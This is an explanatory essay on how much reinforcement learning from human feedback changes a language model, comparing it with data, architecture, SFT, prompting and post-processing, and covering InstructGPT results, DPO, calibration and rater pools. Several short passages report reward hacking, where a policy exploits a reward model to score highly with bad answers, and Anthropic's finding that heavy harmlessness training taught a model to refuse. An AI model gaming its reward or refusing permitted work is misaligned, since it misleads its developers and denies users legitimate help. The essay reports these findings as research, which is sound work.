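# How much reinforcement learning from human feedback changes a language model, compared with data, architecture, prompting and post-processing

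## How human feedback changes a model, and the other ways to shape one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict which answer they would pick, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second network scores highly. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Anthropic has used it for Claude, and Google has used it for Gemini.

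RLHF is one of several ways developers can change how a model behaves. They can also choose different training text, redesign the network, train the model to imitate example answers, write instructions into its prompt, or filter its output. A finished assistant reflects many of these methods at once, so to judge how much of its behaviour comes from RLHF, we need to know what RLHF does to a model and what the other methods could have done instead.

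### From predicting text to scoring answers

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make the passages in a very large body of text more probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, credit this stage with the model's general command of language, factual knowledge and reasoning abilities. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because web pages also contain lists of questions.

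Everything after pretraining is called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the InstructGPT recipe, which later work treats as standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some written by the contractors themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT works the same way as pretraining but uses a far smaller and more uniform set of texts.

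Good demonstrations are slow to write, and for qualities such as tone or politeness no single answer is correct. As Liu and colleagues note, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. OpenAI's contractors therefore ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, with one answer preferred in each.

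To turn pairs into scores, RLHF borrows a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a rater preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Answers with equal scores win half the time each. An answer that scores 2 points higher wins 88% of the time.

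The reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. OpenAI's engineers took a model that had been through SFT, removed the last layer, which produces words, and put in its place one that produces a single number. With y_w for the winner of a pair and y_l for the loser, the reward model trains to minimize

L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ],

where E stands for the average over the recorded comparisons. The loss is small when winners score well above losers. Only the differences count: add ten points to every answer to a prompt and no predicted comparison changes, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. The formula also gives each answer one score for all raters, and so treats their disagreements as noise.

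The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained is now called the policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's policy trained on 31,000 prompts at this stage, none with human labels, because the human judgments had already been used to train the reward model. Developers can also repeat the process with new human feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected new comparisons on its latest models and updated both the reward model and the policy about once a week.

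### What the update does to an answer's probability

If reward were all that mattered, the best policy would give the single highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they stress that a perfect reward model would not prevent it. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. The policy trains to maximize

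E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own answers, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging. The penalty also helps prevent reward over-optimization. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it trained on, so a policy that strays far from them can earn high scores with bad answers.

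This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. For a given prompt, the policy maximizes the average of r − β log(π / π_ref). Divide by −β, and the same policy minimizes the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β, which equals the average of log[ π / (π_ref exp(r/β)) ]. The product π_ref exp(r/β) is nearly a set of probabilities, except that it does not add up to one. Call its total over all answers Z(x) and divide by it:

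π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π_opt, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward / β).

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and B's reward is higher by 2. Only the difference matters, so let A score 0 and B score 2. With β = 1, A keeps its weight of 0.9 and B's becomes 0.1 × e², or about 0.74, so B's share of the total is about 45%. With β = 0.5, B's weight becomes 0.1 × e⁴, or about 5.46, and its share is about 86%.

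Both results used the same rater comparisons and the same reward model, and by the Bradley–Terry formula the raters prefer B 88% of the time in both cases. Whether B ended up as the minority answer or the usual one depended on β, which an engineer chose, and on the reference model's starting probabilities. If the reference model had been split evenly between A and B, a β of 1 would have taken B to 88%. Korbak and colleagues describe this process as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

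If the reference gives another answer, C, a probability of zero, C stays at zero however much the raters would have liked it, because zero times anything is zero. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the penalty, since any policy that gives C a positive probability has an infinite KL divergence from the reference.

Real networks seldom give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but an answer can be so rare that the policy never writes it during training and so never earns a reward for it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, describes a model being trained to use a search tool. All its search queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format check in the same way and the reward stayed flat. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts succeeded, and reinforcement learning could reinforce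 those successes without any change to the reward function.

In the ideal case, then, RLHF reweights behaviour that the reference model already had, but it can still make the model routinely write things that the reference model would almost never have written. An answer with a reference probability of one in a million can become the usual answer if β is small or the reward gap is large. Small changes to each token also compound over a long answer, because the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the probability of each token in a 200-token answer rises by 5%, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times likelier.

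### Where real training leaves the formula

Computing π_opt would require listing every possible answer to a prompt, which no one can do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as an idealized calculation that explains the form of the objective, and PPO as one approximate way to pursue that objective. The approximation can fall short in several ways, some of which considerably affect how far a change spreads.

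The derivation treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights to answer every prompt, a condition that *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) builds into its analysis. Making B likelier on one prompt will therefore usually change the answers to others, including prompts that no rater ever saw. Korbak and colleagues add that the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, in which case training produces something near it. The reward model is also trained on a finite set of comparisons and the policy on a finite set of prompts, so the result for everything else depends on how the network generalizes.

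Spread of this kind can help or hurt. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), on a family of reasoning models from NVIDIA, reports that scores on mathematics and programming tests rose after an RLHF stage with no mathematics or programming prompts. Repetition and verbosity also fell, which may be part of the reason. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of how a team at Amazon post-trained an open model, reports the opposite. Training against a reward model on an unfiltered set of conversational prompts noticeably worsened other abilities, most visibly coding and instruction following. The team dropped the prompts whose recorded answers were missing or degenerate and went ahead with the rest. Neither result could occur if the model's probabilities for each prompt were independent of those for every other prompt.

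The penalty is often weak or absent. Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF used none, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several projects that got better results without one. In the Amazon team's search-training stage, which used a language model's verdicts on answers as the reward, the coefficient was 0.001. With a coefficient that small, the optimal policy would be a collapsed one, because a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds between two answers by e¹⁰⁰⁰. The policy stayed near its starting point mostly because training stopped after 40 steps.

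Even without a penalty, the starting model affects the result of training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a mathematical analysis of reasoning training, finds that an unpenalized policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

Developers can also make the trained model the new reference and train again. Under the formula, k rounds of training at a given β are equivalent to one round at β/k. In the example above, two rounds at β = 1 would take B to 86%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) confirms this equivalence for the reward model's score. But the true reward, which the reward model only estimates, was significantly higher with reference resets than with a lower β. The formula doesn't account for this difference, because both procedures have the same ideal solution.

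### The same formula with other rewards

Strictly, RLHF means reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Writers often also use the name for several related methods that share its mathematics.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, keeps the comparisons and drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their trick is to solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z(x). Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula for a pair of answers to the same prompt, and the awkward Z(x) term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and the reference:

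L = −E[ log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ) ].

Training then raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with a stronger push on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. In theory, DPO and RLHF aim at the same ideal policy, but DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by another model, while RLHF scores answers that the policy writes during training. The Amazon team chose reinforcement learning over DPO for that reason. Liu and colleagues judge that a separate reward model can work better when data are scarce or the assumptions about preferences are wrong, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy network can capture the preferences well. Findings about one method apply only partly to the other. Both are forms of preference optimization, the general term for methods that learn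 from preferred and rejected answers.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model, which compares or grades answers according to written instructions. People still shape the outcome, but they do it by writing a page of criteria instead of making thousands of individual choices. A verifiable reward requires no preference judgments. A program runs the code against unit tests, or checks a mathematical answer against the known one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning with human preferences and with verifiable rewards can share one objective and one solution, and that they differ only in where the reward r comes from. Preferences enter the objective only through r, so a study of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems provides very little evidence about whose values a model learns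 from RLHF.

By 2026 learned rewards had become a modest part of many training recipes. The Amazon team started from an open base model of 106 billion parameters (weights) and trained it in eight stages: SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, coding agents and web search, and finally RLHF. They ordered the stages largely by how easily a model could game the reward. A reward model for open-ended answers is easier to fool than a unit test, so they put RLHF last to give the policy the least time to exploit it.

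What they call RLHF is also quite different from the InstructGPT procedure. They used an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score answers to 75,815 prompts from the dataset that Anthropic's crowdworkers helped create in 2022. They collected no human judgments of their own and did not use the dataset's preference labels in training. The extent to which the result reflects human judgment therefore depends on how another group built the reward model.

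Developers differ in when they use RLHF, and some don't use it at all. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) also describes a short RLHF phase at the end, to polish chat behaviour after several stages of verifiable rewards. Nemotron-Cascade's developers put RLHF first among its reinforcement learning stages, saying that shorter and cleaner answers made the later stages more stable. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers used only verifiable rewards in reinforcement learning, because a program could check the answer to every prompt and a reward model would have added noise. *What Broke & Why* reports that teams working on reasoning and agents often skip preference training entirely. The use of reinforcement learning to train a 2026 model is therefore not evidence that human preferences shaped it much.

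### The other levers

The earliest way to shape a model is to change its pretraining text. Developers can remove, add or repeat documents, which changes what the model learns and which continuations it assigns high probability. Ouyang and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Ngo and colleagues removed documents that a language model associated with a set of trigger phrases. A model trained on the remaining text produced less harmful writing but was slightly worse at predicting language. Changing the text this way requires a pretraining run, and undoing the change requires another.

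Midtraining is a cheaper way to change a model through its data than redoing pretraining. It comes after the bulk of pretraining and before post-training, and it trains the model on a chosen set of documents, such as documents about science or how an assistant should behave. A developer who has kept a copy of the weights from before midtraining can return to it, but then has to repeat every later stage.

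A network's architecture (how many layers it has, how it relates distant words, whether all or only part of it processes each token) limits what the model can compute and determines how much computation each answer takes. Designers settle most of this before pretraining, and a large change afterwards generally means starting over. OpenAI in 2022 and the Amazon team in 2026 both kept the architecture of their starting model, so neither project tested how the same feedback would have changed a different network.

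SFT changes the weights by training the model to imitate examples, and the data and computing power it takes vary widely. InstructGPT used demonstrations for 13,000 prompts. The Amazon team used nine million examples, all from public datasets, and trained for about 13 days on 64 machines with eight processors each. This was the largest use of computing power they could account for, and their reinforcement learning stages ran on 8 to 32 machines. A developer who has the earlier weights can reverse SFT as easily as RLHF, but reversing either is much harder for anyone who has only the finished model.

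Prompting changes a model's answers without changing its weights. A developer can place instructions or sample exchanges ahead of the user's message, and the effect lasts only until that text is removed. Users can often write their own instructions too. Two OpenAI researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prefix for GPT-3, to make its comparison with InstructGPT fair, and the prefix took no other development work. A prefix does add a little computation to every request. Context distillation falls between prompting and fine-tuning, because it trains the model to answer without the prompt as it would have answered with it. Bai and colleagues, who used it, considered it much closer to prompting.

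Post-processing, the last method, acts on answers after the model has produced them. A filter can discard an unacceptable answer and ask for another, a block list can rule out certain words, and a reward model can pick the best of several drafts. Korbak and colleagues point out that such methods can imitate the distribution that RLHF trains toward. They need extra computation for every request, while RLHF needs it once, during training. They also leave the model itself unchanged, so its original behavior returns when they are turned off.

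### Four measures of scope

The question "How much does RLHF change a model?" combines several questions that can have different answers. Four measures describe the scope of a change, and they apply to any method of shaping a model.

Breadth is the range of behaviours that change, including behaviours on prompts unlike any in the training. The final stage of Rufus-Air was narrow in this sense. It raised the model's win rate on a creative writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%, and on hard open-ended prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%, with another language model as the judge. The mathematics and instruction-following scores that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points, but these few tests would not have detected a shift in, say, political opinions.

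The depth of a change is how many weights move and how much the network's internal computation differs. Reinforcement learning is shallow by the number of weights it changes. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters before and after training, and found that reinforcement learning left 70–95% of the weights unchanged, within a small tolerance, while SFT left only about 5–15% unchanged. That number can mislead, because the weights that do change are scattered through nearly every part of the network, according to *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025). The same paper found that training only those weights reproduces almost the same model, and it attributes the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model already generates. Both studies cover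 reinforcement learning fine-tuning in general, so neither isolates the effect of human preferences.

Persistence is how well a change survives a long conversation, a user's attempt to argue the model out of it, or further training. Each stage of a recipe like Rufus-Air's updates the same weights as the one before, so a later stage can undo earlier gains. Rufus-Air's gains mostly lasted. Its score on a graduate-level science test was 73.5 after the reasoning stage and 73.4 two stages later, although one measurement in between was 67.9.

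A model's expressed values are the positions it takes, the requests it refuses and the moral judgments it gives, as well as whose views these resemble. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with broader human values.

A change to a model can be large by one measure and small by another. One sentence in a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before every conversation) that tells a model to argue for a political party could alter its answers on hundreds of topics. That change is broad and has a large effect on the values the model expresses, but its depth is zero because it alters no weights, and it lasts only until someone deletes the sentence. Fine-tuning a model to write dates in another format might alter many weights and survive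 months of use without affecting its values at all.

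## InstructGPT: human feedback against model size, prompting and demonstrations

InstructGPT was the first large comparison of human feedback, model size, prompting and demonstrations on one family of models. OpenAI made versions of GPT-3 with a better prompt, with demonstrations and with human feedback, and had people judge them all on the same kinds of request. The study appeared in March 2022, and its models were far weaker than today's. Its best-known result is that raters preferred a tuned model to an untuned one more than a hundred times its size. The study's data justify a narrower claim than that feedback matters more than size.

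### How OpenAI ran the comparison

Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-3 at three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters), all with the same basic design. They compared raw GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt (a prefix containing sample exchanges), GPT-3 after SFT, and GPT-3 after SFT and RLHF. They also ran a version of RLHF that mixed in some ordinary pretraining, which they call InstructGPT. A single 6-billion-parameter reward model scored answers for policies of every size.

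The source of the prompts also differed between stages. Contractors wrote nearly 90% of the prompts for the demonstrations, because customers seldom sent the original GPT-3 prompts written as instructions. Customers supplied about 80% of the prompts for the comparisons and all of those for the reinforcement learning stage, in which the model being trained generated about 256,000 answers. For the largest model, SFT and RLHF together took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining.

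The test prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. Almost half of the prompts in OpenAI's dataset were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Raters compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Many of these raters had also supplied the training data, which could have biased the result, but a second group who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

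### What the prompt, the demonstrations and the comparisons each added

Raters liked GPT-3 more with a few-shot prompt, more still after SFT, and most after RLHF. At 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to raw GPT-3 85% of the time, to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71% of the time, and to the SFT model 73.4% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the prompt.

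The Bradley–Terry formula can roughly divide the gain between SFT and RLHF, though OpenAI did not do this. A win rate of 85% corresponds to a score gap of about 1.7, and one of 73.4% to a gap of about 1.0. If the gaps add up, the RLHF step contributed 1.0 of the 1.7 and SFT the other 0.7. The same calculation gives the few-shot prompt about 0.8, slightly more than SFT, although OpenAI's raters ranked it below SFT. The split is therefore only approximate, but neither SFT nor RLHF accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

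RLHF's lead over SFT also reflects differences in the data. The human comparisons used for RLHF covered over two and a half times as many prompts as the demonstrations, and most of the comparison prompts came from customers, as the test prompts did. OpenAI did not train an SFT model on an equally large set of demonstrations for customers' prompts, so we can't tell how much of the lead came from reinforcement learning and how much from having more human data that better matched the test. RLHF also started from a slightly different SFT model than the one it was tested against. The starting model had made two passes through the demonstrations, with some pretraining text mixed in, while the other had made 16.

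A side experiment suggests that the match between training and test prompts matters a good deal. OpenAI fine-tuned two versions of the largest GPT-3, each on about a million examples, one from FLAN and the other from T0, which are public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions. Raters preferred their answers to the SFT model's only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time, respectively, although the SFT model had learned from roughly an eightieth as many examples. Ouyang and colleagues note that public datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

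### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

RLHF improved truthfulness much more than SFT did. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. With its standard prompt and trained models scoring the answers, the largest GPT-3's answers were both true and informative 25% of the time. SFT raised this only to 27%, while RLHF raised it to 75%, or 69% with pretraining mixed in. SFT raised the share of true answers from 28% to 52%, but many of the additional true answers were uninformative. Human raters found a smaller improvement from RLHF than the automatic scores showed. On tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

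The effect on toxic language depended on the instructions. When OpenAI told the models to be respectful, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 0.196, against 0.233 for GPT-3. With no such instruction, the scores were almost identical. When OpenAI asked for maximally biased and offensive language, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 scored 0.285. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive. This fits OpenAI's guidance to raters, which put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training and reversed that order only for the final evaluation.

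InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3, and more biased when instructed to be respectful. OpenAI tested this by giving the models pairs of sentences that differed in a detail such as a pronoun or a name, and measuring how strongly each model favoured one of the two.

### The alignment tax

RLHF also made GPT-3 worse at some things it had done well. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples:

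| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | SFT and RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

OpenAI trained the mixed version on eight passages of pretraining text for every answer the policy wrote, using the ordinary pretraining objective. This recovered most of the loss with little effect on raters' preferences, but it doubled the training time. It recovered less when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and the mixed version scored 15.2. SFT had already lowered the score to 15.8, so part of the loss came from the demonstrations.

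A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem. When OpenAI raised the coefficient to 100 times its usual value on the smallest model, the model still did worse on DROP and SQuADv2, and its reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty measures drift only on the prompts used in training. If customers seldom ask for translations, the penalty does not directly preserve the model's ability to translate, whereas pretraining text covers a far wider range of language.

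Some of the loss may also come from style. SQuADv2 and DROP score an answer by the words it shares with a short reference answer, so a correct answer in a full, polite sentence scores lower. OpenAI did not test how much of the drop this explains.

Anthropic's results a month later were more favourable. Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on about 140,000 comparisons, without a stage of human demonstrations or any pretraining text mixed in. RLHF lowered the small models' average score on a set of standard language tests. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every test except TriviaQA, which asks for factual trivia. Their scores stayed level when the prompt included examples. This suggests that RLHF mainly taught the large models to recognize what a question was asking for,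 which worked examples also make clear.

The same explanation may hold for programming. Bai and colleagues also applied RLHF to models that Anthropic had already fine-tuned on Python code. The larger models got better at writing code even though the human feedback contained hardly any, and Bai and colleagues attributed this to better instruction following.

The two studies are hard to compare because they shared almost no benchmarks. Anthropic's tests were largely multiple choice, where a chatty style doesn't lower the score. Bai and colleagues also caution that their crowdworkers had mostly judged answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the feedback may have suited large models better than small ones. The alignment tax has also persisted, since the coding loss that the Amazon team found in 2026 was a version of it.

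Anthropic's experiments also show that the effect of human feedback depends heavily on what people are asked to judge. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer in some conversations and the more harmful one in others, where they were trying to provoke the model. A reward model trained on only one kind of judgment did worse than chance at predicting the other. Policies trained only for helpfulness were much easier to provoke into harmful answers, while too much training on harmlessness taught a policy to refuse. Bai and colleagues attribute the refusals to having asked crowdworkers to pick the worst answers, which never taught the model what a good reply to a harmful request would be.

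A controlled test of the feedback's source used two helpful models, trained with the same algorithm and settings on equally large sets of comparisons. One set contained only answers from the earliest model, and the other included answers from later, better ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the second set.

### Did feedback matter more than size?

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make a model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, at least on their customers' tasks. This is well supported as a claim about raters' preferences, but it doesn't show that the small model was more capable. Raw GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT at the same size wrote the story. Raters will usually prefer a mediocre attempt to no attempt,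 so a small model can win many comparisons just by answering.

The larger model did better on tasks that both models attempted. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored below the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on all eight benchmarks that OpenAI ran with worked examples. It got 56% on HellaSwag against 79%, and 58 on SQuADv2 against 70. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) found a much wider gap on a task that required models to remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time. GPT-3 with 175 billion succeeded 38.5% of the time, and InstructGPT at that size 35.6%. OpenAI offered the models in this test under the InstructGPT name, but their training may have differed in detail from that of the models in OpenAI's own study. Even so, tuning made little difference to this skill compared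 with size.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a more direct test of how post-training affects ability. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after post-training. The prompts for both versions included worked examples, so the base model did not have to infer the task. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%.

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Many of these exams have only a few dozen questions, so some of the change is noise, but an unchanged average does not show that every subject stayed the same. OpenAI also left out essays and other written answers because its way of collecting them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The multiple-choice average therefore doesn't measure that advantage, which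 is real for users.

GPT-4's post-training also combined RLHF with other methods. Part of the reward came from GPT-4 itself, which classified answers according to written rules about what to refuse, and OpenAI added further demonstrations. Post-training again improved truthfulness. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, while the post-trained model was much better.

GPT-4's flat exam average is good evidence about preference-based post-training in 2023 but poor evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because later training methods apply it differently. *Lecture 1* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's answers more direct, better formatted and more useful, and associates better reasoning in models such as OpenAI's o1 with reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks.

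### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI reported that post-training made GPT-4's calibration significantly worse on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. The base model was close to this ideal.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which reprints OpenAI's charts, explains why a base model tends to be calibrated. If it were systematically overconfident, scaling down its confident predictions would make it better at predicting text, and pretraining would push it in that direction. RLHF has a different objective. Suppose a calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 60%, and the reward model scores that answer 2 points above the only alternative. With β = 1, the formula for the ideal policy raises the answer's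 probability to 92%, even though the answer is no more likely to be correct than before.

Much of the lost information seems to be recoverable. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that models trained by Anthropic's 2022 recipe at first appeared badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the model's probabilities, largely fixed this on several tests. With two possible answers, this lowers a confidence of 97% to 80%. The same temperature worked for every test, which suggests that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence while largely preserving how it ranked answers by reliability. The paper warns that heavier training might cause damage that changing the temperature could not fix.

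Developers can also ask the model how sure it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a Llama 2 chat model, and found that the confidence the models stated in words was generally better calibrated than their token probabilities. For GPT-4, this held even after a temperature correction.

Post-trained models also differ widely in calibration. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to medical licensing questions were right 93% of the time when its confidence was about 96%. GPT-3.5's answers were right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. GPT-4 was still far better calibrated on these questions than GPT-3.5, despite any calibration it lost in post-training.

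*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on TriviaQA and found that post-training did not always hurt calibration. Calibration was better in models trained with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and worse in those trained with only one of the two. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.042 larger for a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, and 0.073 and 0.015 larger for two models trained with SFT alone. The models came from different projects rather than from a single recipe with stages removed, so differences in training data could explain part of the pattern.

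## Who the raters are and whose preferences they represent

The preferences in RLHF come from a rater pool, the people whose comparisons train the reward model. An unrepresentative pool can still have little effect on the finished model, because raters also follow written instructions and can choose only among the answers they are shown. To judge whose preferences a model reflects, we need to look at the raters, their instructions and the answers they compared.

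### From 40 contractors to thousands of raters

OpenAI found InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It tested how often candidates agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and how well they answered delicate prompts. It also asked candidates which cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive content for, since it could not legally hire by demographic group. OpenAI made the final choice subjectively, using 75% agreement with the researchers as a rough cutoff.

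Nineteen contractors, about half the team, answered a voluntary survey. Roughly three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or over, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, and American, at 17%, or only three or four people per nationality.

Two contractors judging the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time. Leaving ties aside, we would see that rate if 84% of the team preferred one answer in every pair and 16% preferred the other. Most comparisons had only one judge, so with that split about one label in six would record the minority view. A second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed with one another 77% of the time, so screening does not seem to have produced the agreement.

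Researchers and customers influenced the result along with the contractors. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI had admitted the customers whose prompts it used from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. The contractors' own values also had limited influence, because only about 8% of the comparison prompts asked for opinionated content and about 1% for a moral judgment.

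The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgments still come from very few people, some of whom work for the model's developer.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a very different pool of raters. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about their values, two about something controversial and two about anything at all. Participants scored the answers on a scale from 1 to 100 whose numbers they couldn't see, and had no guidelines about what made an answer good. The pool included British and American samples matched to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. But all the participants spoke English, and the pool as a whole leaned white, Western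 and educated.

PRISM's rankings of the 21 models depended on who was judging. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama 7B fell seven in Asia. Some of this variation may be chance, because random groups of 100 participants also produced noisy rankings.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting one group pick a model for everyone. The American sample as a whole tended to like the model chosen by 100 American men less than the one chosen by 100 representative Americans. A group of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the whole sample than a representative group did, but worse for non-white participants, so average satisfaction can hide a loss to a minority. When the most popular model was among the up to four answers shown, it was an American participant's first choice only 45% of the time. The participants chose between finished models, so the simulation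 does not show how much models trained on each group's ratings would differ.

A wide pool of annotators does not guarantee varied preferences either. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, with three to five judging each pair of answers. Its builders then dropped pairs on which even the three closest judgments were far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. This filter improves the data if the disagreement comes from error, but it also discards some of the variety in preferences.

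### The answers on offer

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) found a more basic limit on what a diverse pool of raters can contribute. They measured values on two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from worldwide surveys. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

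The team took PRISM's prompts and replaced its human raters with a GPT-4o judge that always favoured answers expressing one kind of value, such as traditional values. They used the judge's choices to tune two Llama models by SFT, by DPO and by reinforcement learning. When the judge chose among PRISM's original answers, the tuned models beat their untuned versions only about half the time. When it chose among answers that a single model had written to differ from one another, the tuned models won about 70–90% of the time.

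The judge was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the answers. Even raters who were all traditionalists would have barely changed these models if they had seen only the usual answers, because few of those answers were traditional.

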